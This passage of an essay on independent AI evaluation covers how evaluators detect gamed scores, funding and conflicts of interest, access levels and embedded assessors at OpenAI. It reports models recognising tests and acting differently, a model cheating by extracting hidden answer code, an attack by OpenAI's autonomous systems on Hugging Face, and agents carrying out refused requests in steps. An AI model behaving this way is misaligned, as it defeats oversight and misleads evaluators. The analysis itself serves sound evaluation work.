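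Good behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 100 test runs. If the runs represented real use, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than about 3% of the time. But if the model mentioned in 60 of the runs that it might be in a test, the evaluator could rely only on the other 40, which would raise the limit to about 7%. Even that is optimistic, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests in under 1% of cases, according to research that Li and colleagues cite.

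Bad behaviour also needs careful interpretation, since a model may break rules because it believes that nothing in the test is real. That belief can be mistaken, as it may have been in UK AISI's July incident.

Li and colleagues recommend publishing how recognisable a test is alongside its results. Evaluators can also run the same task in a more realistic and a more artificial form, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. To get closest to real use, they can take real conversations, with the users' permission, and have the model write the next reply. This makes the test more realistic but doesn't remove every clue. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in a conversation, the style of the original model still affected whether the conversation looked real.

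### What to do about a suspicious score

An evaluator that checks many models will sometimes suspect an honest developer. Suppose 10 of 200 published scores are seriously inflated, and a check catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of honest scores. It will flag 8 inflated scores and about 9 or 10 honest ones, so more than half of the flags will be wrong. If the evaluator could cut the false alarm rate to 1% without missing more of the inflated scores, about four in five flagged scores would be inflated. An evaluator should therefore investigate an unusual result further before concluding that the score was gamed.

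The evaluator should first look for its own mistakes, such as a changed setting or a faulty answer key. It can then repeat the comparison with new questions matched to the originals, and add a check that fails for different reasons, such as testing whether the model can recite the original questions. New questions that happen to be too hard could lower a model's score, but they would not make it recite the originals. Suspicious results on both checks are therefore much stronger evidence than two bad results on similar sets of new questions. The evaluator should also apply the same checks to rival models to learn whether the suspicious result is unusual.

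The evaluator should notify the developer and give it the scores, the method and a fixed time to reply, but not the secret questions. The developer can search its training data, identify the version it submitted and propose an innocent explanation. The evaluator should then test that explanation, as California's regulator did when it measured emissions from the recalled Volkswagens.

If the doubt remains, the evaluator should publish it with the developer's reply. In the worked example, a fair notice would give the unexplained 5-point drop, its interval of −0.6 to 10.6 points and the older model's results. It would not use the word "cheating". An adjusted score also needs a warning. For example, counting every recited question as wrong lowers the Baidu model's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, which probably greatly understates its ability.

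An evaluator should withdraw a score when it no longer supports the claim attached to it, for example because the developer submitted a different model from the one it sells. The evaluator doesn't need to prove intent. It should replace the score with a public note giving the reason and the date, and restore the score if the developer shows that the finding was wrong. An evaluator can also decline to publish a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model had so often said that it was being tested.

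## Choosing who runs the tests and who pays

An evaluator that withdraws a leading developer's score may lose that developer's funding, cooperation or both. Whether it can withstand the loss depends on who employs the testers and who funds them.

### Six kinds of operator

Government institutes can pay specialists out of taxes and can handle classified information. UK AISI focuses on misuse such as biological weapons and hacking, AI's effects on society, and systems that act by themselves. It sells nothing to developers, but it needs their goodwill to test unreleased models, and it answers to ministers. In February 2025 the British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute and changed its mission. The Federation of American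 Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions will further weaken the independence of American agencies. The same risk applies to NIST's AITE testbed.

Nonprofits are more independent of ministers but depend on donors. METR is funded by donations and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. A developer could therefore raise METR's costs by withdrawing that access, even though it has never funded METR. Donors' money can also depend on the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient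 Giving, and that the funder's next wave of funding depends on two AI companies' stock market listings.

The members of MLCommons, the consortium that supplied prompts for the double-blind pilot, include AI developers and chip makers. They contribute engineers, and their fees can fund a benchmark for years. But a developer on the committee learns what a test will cover, and can argue against tests it expects to do badly on. A consortium can limit this by keeping the questions secret from its members.

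Universities have experts in almost every subject a test might cover, and academics build careers on publishing. But universities are worse at maintaining tests, because students graduate and few grants pay for checking old answer keys. Stanford has kept HELM going, but Chatbot Arena did not stay academic. It began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and in 2025 it became a company and raised $100 million from investors, so the votes its users contribute now go to a business.

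Commercial testers can grow quickly because clients pay them. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* describes an agreement under which the US AI Safety Institute helps create tests and Scale AI runs them. Developers choose whether to share their results with the institute, so they can withhold bad ones. Scale AI also sells training data to developers, and in June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company. Its tests may still be good, but readers have reason to distrust a ranking in which Meta's models do well.

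A community-governed platform such as PeerBench has no single keeper whom a developer or minister could pressure, but it shows parts of each test to more people. The table gives a rough judgement of all six.

| Operator | Expertise | Continuity | Secrecy | Exposure to developers | Exposure to politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute (UK AISI) | High, especially in security | Good until priorities change | Strong | Moderate, through access | High |
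| Nonprofit (METR) | High, but few staff | Depends on donors | Good | Moderate, through access and hiring | Low |
| Consortium (MLCommons) | High in engineering | Good while members pay | Mixed | High, through membership | Low |
| University (Stanford, HELM) | Broad | Weak | Mixed | Varies with funding | Moderate, through grants |
| Company (Scale AI) | High | Good while clients pay | Good | High, through clients and owners | Low, unless the state is a client |
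| Community platform (PeerBench) | Uneven | Unproven | Weaker | Varies with who joins | Low |

Splitting the work between operators makes it harder for any one payer to control all of it. The chemists could write questions at a university, have a government laboratory hold and run them, and ask outside scientists to check both. Something similar has already happened by accident, in government tests that depended partly on private donations. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, notes that the British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release using benchmarks it had funded.

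### Late disclosure at FrontierMath

Epoch AI published FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its several hundred original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch posted a revised version of its paper that acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time.

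Some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

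Later that month, Epoch explained in *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark* (2025) that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems that OpenAI would get without the solutions.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, compared with the 25% OpenAI reported in December. However, OpenAI had used more computing power for its result, the released model was a different version, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score close to Epoch's. The drop is therefore weak evidence on whether access to the problems helped.

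A developer can also benefit from holding a test without training on it, for example by choosing between versions of a model according to how well they solve the problems. A held-out set of 50 can detect only a large effect of this kind. If a model solves 25% of 250 problems that its developer has seen, the standard error of the difference between that score and its score on 50 unseen ones is

√(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50) ≈ 6.7 points.

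The score on the unseen problems would have to be about 13 points lower than the original score, a drop of roughly half, for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

Epoch could have avoided most of the damage with a contract that let it name the funder from the first day, banned training and tuning, and gave it ownership of a larger held-out set. The mathematicians could then have decided whether to write problems for OpenAI.

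### Sponsorship at ARC Prize

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, also takes money from developers it tests, but it disclosed this itself. Five AI developers are sponsoring its third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in which models must work out how to play unfamiliar games. The money is meant to pay for more and better games, the software that runs them, and efforts to get researchers to use them. ARC Prize says that donations do not affect its scoring and that all the sponsors have accepted its standard testing policy.

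The same announcement introduced ARC Prize Verified. Developers had been publishing ARC-AGI scores that were hard to compare because they came from different versions of the puzzles and different prompts. Now ARC Prize recognises only scores from its own tests on hidden puzzles and gives those a badge on its leaderboard. It also recruited four academics, from New York University, UCLA, Columbia and the Santa Fe Institute, to oversee the hidden tests, audit the method and help write public guidance on good practice.

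This is much better than a secret contract. Having five sponsors also helps, since an evaluator risks less by offending one of five than by offending its only one. But ARC Prize chose the panel, whose task is to check how ARC Prize tests models. A sponsor could more easily influence what ARC Prize builds, perhaps by suggesting games that suit its models, and an audit of the scoring would not detect that. To guard against this, the academics would need to see how the money affects the choice of games and be free to publish their disagreements.

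### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

FrontierMath and ARC Prize show how payment could influence a test, but not how often it does. The best evidence on that comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The factories used to choose and pay the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, run with the regulator.

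The experiment covered 473 factories, and the researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system. It had three main features.

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. Independent technicians visited a random sample of the factories soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again. These visits are called back-checks.

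In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the technicians' readings. The other factories kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The more honest audits also led factories to cut emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

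Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest people. But the researchers changed several things together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The factories also faced penalties for pollution, whereas a poor benchmark score may only embarrass a developer.

### Financial auditing after Enron

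Financial auditing is a less encouraging precedent. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen risked losing both fees if it challenged Enron's accounts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The act banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring auditors. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another after five years. Members of the audit team must generally wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the client. A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, registers audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them. Listed companies pay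 for the board through a compulsory fee.

However, the company under audit still pays its auditor, the same arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat. In about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the board's inspectors found that the auditor had not collected enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors look for risky audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower, and missing evidence does not mean that the accounts were wrong. The reforms also applied to the whole country at once, so unlike in Gujarat, there is no unaffected group for comparison.

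### Which remedies suit a small field

AI has only a few leading developers and perhaps a dozen well-known outside evaluators. Some auditing remedies suit a field this small better than others.

Back-checks should be easy to adapt to AI evaluation, because having a second evaluator rerun part of a test costs less than sending a technician to a factory. If the second evaluator reruns a random 20% of the tasks, the first has about a 49% chance of being caught if it falsified three results, and about an 89% chance if it falsified ten. The second evaluator needs access to the same version of the model and must run each task enough times to account for random variation.

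Random assignment is harder because it requires a pool of auditors who can all do the job, and very few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If only three can, a developer knows that one of them will test its model, and it may do business with all three. Random assignment would still stop the developer from choosing the most lenient evaluator, and evaluators could not win more work by being lenient.

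A central pool is easy to set up with so few payers, but a voluntary one is fragile. If five developers each pay a fifth of the budget, any of them can threaten to cut it by 20%. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund started by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. This would make testers less dependent on any one developer. It would do little to protect a tester whose findings embarrassed all the developers, unless they had committed the money for several years or someone else controlled it.

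The Federation of American Scientists combines several of these remedies. It wants Congress to create a clearinghouse that accredits AI auditors, collects fees from the industry and decides which auditor examines which developer. The fees would be opt-in, unlike those that Sarbanes–Oxley requires listed companies to pay. That seems the weakest part of the plan, since a developer that expects a bad audit has the most reason to stay out.

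Accreditation also requires agreement on what makes an evaluator competent and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on this question. Entry requirements that are too strict will leave the few existing evaluators without competition, while overly loose ones will let developers buy official approval from the least demanding evaluator. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

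Waiting periods for staff are more of a problem in AI than in accountancy, because many of the people able to test a leading model have worked for a company that builds one. A ban on testing any model for several years after leaving a developer would exclude much of the workforce. A narrower rule could bar people only from testing their former employer's models, but they would still be testing its competitors' models.

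### AEF-1 and its critics

The evaluators have written their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* in December 2025. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and ends with a checklist for evaluators. It covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods, and the protection of sensitive information. The evaluator must at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally has access to its inner workings. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power to explore what it finds, and decides the scope, the method, and how to present the results. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did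 not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and section 2.4 requires clear disclosure of potential conflicts of interest.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks and helped to write AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard. It asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and takes no money from others, and it discloses the arrangement in each public report. No payment depends on the result. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio says whether any deletions affect its conclusions. It also keeps a held-out set and gives developers only summary scores.

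These rules are sensible, but the hope of a contract next year can still influence an evaluator whose fee does not depend on this year's result. For auditors in Gujarat, needing the factory to hire them again was enough of an incentive to report false readings.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argued in November that the Forum's members are too close to the industry to be called independent. The essay traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies, through charities they fund, to the evaluators, and tracks staff moving between all three. It compares this to investors in oil companies funding the groups that inspect those companies. METR's own policy includes a similar test of whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment much less after reading the full details of its staff's conflicts of interest.

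People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to the AEF-1 standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December, then listed what its checklist misses.

The first gap is in the checklist's question about employment, which asks whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month can answer no, and so can someone negotiating for a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman found an evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic who was in talks with the company about a job, and a former OpenAI employee credited on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The evidence for the first case is METR's own disclosure of the talks in its report, even though the answer on the checklist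 was "No".

The second gap is control by a competitor. Section 2.2 covers only the developer under test, so it would not stop OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that tests Anthropic, or the reverse. Section 2.4 would at least require the evaluator to disclose any shares a competitor holds in it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

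Another gap Bak-Coleman lists is that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor with shares in a developer might lose money if an evaluator's report lowered the company's value, and the evaluator's staff may know this even if no one mentions it. In the first essay, Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and answers that the structure matters more than individual intentions and that the public has to find the independence believable.

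Neither essay shows that a tie changed a finding. An evaluator with a conflict may still be right, and the general duty in section 2.4 to disclose relevant conflicts arguably already covers job talks and recent employment. But people forget or misjudge general duties, which is why checklists exist, and a specific question about the past four years would take a minute to answer. Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 should ask it. Donors' shares are harder to disclose because an evaluator may not know what its donors own. It could ask every large donor what shares it owns and publish the answers, including refusals.

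AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September open letter about evaluators who work inside a developer, goes further than AEF-1 on one point. Its signatories want no leading AI company to own or govern such an evaluator, or to have other significant business with it, which also rules out control by a competitor. The letter is less clear about whether a small investment like the one in Goodfire would be acceptable. The signatories also want funding to continue when an evaluator's findings are unflattering, but the letter does not specify where the money should come from.

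### Who designs a test and who can run it

An evaluator can be free of conflicts of interest and still be unable to run its own test. Adan and colleagues studied this problem in November 2026 with a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into design authority, which is deciding what to test and how, and infrastructure authority, which is controlling the computers, data, money and model access the test needs.

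A screening of more than 200 sources found twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 with enough documentation to study. Three researchers independently classified each project and then settled their disagreements.

| Who held authority | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders controlled the infrastructure and all or most of the design | 4 | None or minimal in two; not assessed in two |
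| Africans led the design without controlling any infrastructure | 5 | Partial in three; limited to criticism or analysis in two |
| Africans led the design and controlled some or all of the infrastructure | 3 | High in two; partial in one |

Both highly independent projects were cheap. For one study, Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition using about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a foundation grant. A South African team used university computers and some rented ones to measure how well models recognise sentiment. It had no outside funding and relied on volunteers. By contrast, the African research community Masakhane designed a benchmark called Uhura and tested OpenAI's models on it with free credits from OpenAI. Another project, IrokoBench, had to combine short-term credits from five sources.

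Infrastructure and independence are linked partly by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They acknowledge this and do not treat twelve cases as a statistical result. They also classify a charitable grant as money that the evaluator controls, since the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the project. Bak-Coleman would object that the evaluator may need another grant afterwards. An evaluator with a three-year grant is therefore less protected as the grant nears its end.

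To find out whether poverty alone explained the pattern, Adan and colleagues looked at three joint testing exercises by the international network of government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own. Neither Kenya nor Canada ran a model in any exercise, according to the published records. Canada translated and annotated material in Cantonese and Farsi and wrote the analysis for both, much as Kenya did for Kiswahili. So national wealth does not fully explain who ran the tests, although Canada may have preferred its role.

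This division of work may have made errors harder to catch. In the exercise on AI agents, the automatic grader was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network had no Indian member, and others had built the grader used for Kenya's tasks. Kiswahili speakers with control over the grader would have been well placed to notice its mistakes, though Adan and colleagues cannot show that a different division of work would have fixed it. They recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise.

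All twelve African projects relied on temporary resources, and none had its own computing power, a permanent team and funding for several years. A benchmark needs all three, because an evaluator has to test each new model and replace leaked questions.

### Public funding and what testing costs

Two reasons to want public money are that current funding is temporary and that evaluation infrastructure is a public good. A developer that pays for a test gains from a good result and loses from a bad one, so it will not willingly pay for the tests that other people most need. Donors have filled the gap, but Tech Policy Press calls their support unpredictable and insufficient. Demand for evaluation may also grow soon. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits.

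Governments can pay outside organisations to run some tests instead of having civil servants run them all. ARC Prize's *Benchmarks Matter* recommends a benchmarking office inside NIST or another American agency, which would maintain a set of important tests, report the results and work with outside organisations. The model is the National Science Foundation and DARPA, which fund much research at universities and companies. ARC Prize has an interest in the proposal because it would be eligible for the money, but the arrangement would spread expertise and make it harder for a single minister to stop all testing.

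Ministers could still cut the budget. A compulsory levy on developers, with the rate set in law and an independent board to spend it, would give testers some protection from both politicians and developers. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board works roughly this way, with a budget of about $400 million in 2025. AI testing would need far less at first, because there are only a handful of leading developers, compared with thousands of listed companies.

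Nobody has published a good account of what independent testing costs. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became UK AISI, and in 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute. These sums and Redwood Research's $36 million cover research and other work as well as tests, so they don't show what running a benchmark costs.

In a rough budget for the chemists' test, almost all the money goes to staff and questions. If each question costs $400 to write and check, the first 500 cost $200,000, and replacing 100 every quarter costs $160,000 a year. Three staff cost another $450,000 a year. If the chemists test 20 models a year, ask each question ten times and pay 5 cents an answer, they need 100,000 answers, which cost $5,000. After the first year they would spend about $615,000 annually, less than 1% of it on using the models.

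Testing agents on 100 long tasks, with five attempts at each and the same 20 models, would take 10,000 runs. At $25 a run, about what it cost the CRUX agent to build and submit its app, those runs would add $250,000 a year. At that price, free credits from developers would be much more tempting, and losing them would hurt more.

The prices are invented, but salaries and new questions would still be the largest costs in the first budget if answers cost ten times as much. A one-off grant for "building a benchmark" would therefore not cover the main costs. The chemists need several years of funding, and preferably a year's budget in reserve, so that they have time to find new funders if they publish a result their current ones dislike.

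## Getting access to models and making results count

An evaluator with funding, good questions and no conflicts of interest can still depend on the developer for a model to test. The access the developer grants largely determines what the evaluator can find out.

### What each level of access can reveal

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model ranges from black-box, where the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, to white-box, where the evaluator can also see and change the model's internals. Grey-box access includes only some of the internals.

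| What the evaluator gets | What it can reveal | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public service | How the product behaves for customers | Abilities that safeguards hide |
| An unreleased model | Dangerous abilities, in time to delay the release | Changes the developer makes after the test |
| A version without safeguards | The most harm the model could do if its safeguards failed | How well the safeguards work |
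| Reasoning traces | Whether a low score comes from refusal, holding back or inability | Reasoning the model doesn't write down |
| Internals | Hidden abilities and signs that the model recognises a test | How the company uses the model |
| Company records and staff | Whether the company follows its own rules | Whatever the records and staff leave out |

Suppose the chemists from the earlier example add some questions about explosives, and the public version of a model answers 2% of them. The model may know nothing about explosives, or it may be refusing to answer. If a version without refusal training answers 70%, the safeguards explain the low score, and someone who stole the model or bypassed its safeguards could get those answers.

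Grey-box access can make a score more precise. An evaluator who can see that a model puts a 60% probability on the right option doesn't need to ask the question repeatedly to estimate how often the model gets it right. On the chemists' test, with the variances used earlier, this would remove the 0.9-point standard error for accuracy on those 500 questions, but it would reduce the standard error for accuracy on questions of that kind in general only from 1.8 points to 1.5. The method works best on multiple-choice questions that the model answers without reasoning first.

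Evaluators can also train the model further on their own examples, which may bring out abilities that prompting misses. White-box access also lets them search for hidden behaviour directly. Apollo Research (2026), which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that evaluators need this access because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that can fake good behaviour in its answers may be less able to fake its internal signals, although methods for reading those signals are still imperfect.

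Information about a model is often as scarce as access to it. What developers share ranges from a yes-or-no assurance to full reports and transcripts from their internal tests. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Full reports and transcripts would let an outsider see whether a developer had tested its model badly or reported only the better results.

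Evaluators need time to fix broken tests and adapt their methods to each new model. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They think three weeks or less is usually enough only for existing tests and basic prompting. Over a longer period, though, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer describe the released version.

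Deeper access increases the risk of leaks, and an evaluator who works with several developers could accidentally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues believe developers can manage most of these risks with temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and interfaces that expose some internals without handing over the weights. The enclaves described earlier may eventually help too.

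### The developers' position and the auditing proposal

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the leading developers' view. They accept that outsiders can confirm a company's tests, apply different methods, or supply expertise it lacks. But they say outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones, and they recommend them "where appropriate", with assessors given only the minimum information necessary. They also warn that few organisations can do the work well and that repeating a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power.

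Some of this caution is reasonable. A company whose model is far from any dangerous threshold may need only a brief check, and an unqualified assessor could leak secrets and find nothing. But the developer decides what is appropriate, so a company with something to hide could use the same language to refuse access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors much more power. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, systems and practices, based on secure access to non-public information. It recommends that audits cover the whole company, because tests of a single model can be misleading.

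A company may run a riskier model internally than the one it submits for testing. It may change a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, a model may refuse harmful requests in a chat but carry them out in small steps as an agent. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards.

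The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | Length and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
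| 2, moderate | Months; some internals, safety documents and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of results | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full internals and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
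| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, the auditor trusts most of what the company says. At the second, the auditor reruns some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second, as a near-term goal, for those closest to the state of the art. In January 2026, they expected the second level to become feasible by mid-2026, and the third and fourth levels possibly in 2027 if investment began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

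An auditor who can't get the necessary evidence should say so and draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. Audit findings should also expire when the facts behind them change. To stop auditors from becoming lenient, Brundage and colleagues want a body that inspects them, like the American accounting board set up after Enron.

The levels are useful for stopping a company from presenting a three-week test as a full inspection. They have not yet been shown to catch a dishonest developer, and the highest two depend on technology that still needs development. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that could become auditors, so they have an interest in the market they propose.

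### Access in late 2026

Outside evaluators already get more access than the public does. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without safeguards, the raw reasoning traces, a guide to its harness and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public summary. METR disclosed this at the top of the summary, so readers at least know that OpenAI could have objected to something in it.

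METR reports on companies as well as models. Its pilot Frontier Risk Report, published in May, used a questionnaire for developers to examine the procedures and controls around models. In November it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that assessment raised concerns about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people called for new regulation. No public benchmark could have answered METR's question, because the evidence lies in how a company works.

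The next step is embedding evaluators inside a developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late, because a model can do harm while the company is still developing it or using it internally. The article's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, the public model library. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders would normally test a model.

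After details of that attack emerged, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give them "employee-like access". The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published on 18 September, cites similar calls from Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its more than 100 signatories asked every frontier company to embed several evaluators and let them publish the terms of their access and any disagreements. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

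On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments differ.

- Apollo has a team of six for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about whether models try to subvert human control, covering training, tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.
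- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitoring may have missed. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second assessment, of the monitoring itself.
- Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks much like contract work.

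Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms that give the evaluators real rights but leave OpenAI in control of access. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions, though OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

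Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo is right about when the danger begins, those are the models that embedding most needs to cover. An unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a serious finding would reach someone with authority over the company, but the public might never learn of it.

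Conversations with staff are another weak point. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial discussion. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but considers it well short of Altman's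 promise. He adds that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, a different set of commitments, and did not mention the promise.

Transluce's pilot probably falls between the first and second levels defined by Brundage and colleagues. It includes internal documents and transcripts, but it is short and covers only part of the company. Apollo's longer project comes closer to the second level.

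### The OpenAI dismissals

A month before OpenAI announced its assessors, a dispute showed how sensitive contact between staff and evaluators can be. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said its investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

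The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company has to be able to punish someone who leaks secrets, and an evaluator needs employees who can point out problems the documents omit. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, agreed before an assessment starts, would make both easier. The rules should also let employees report a concern without their manager's approval. Otherwise, an employee who remembers the October dismissals may decide it is safer to say nothing.

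### Why access is not enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* asks how to ensure that promised access produces useful results. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the difficulty. METR had several kinds of privileged access, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

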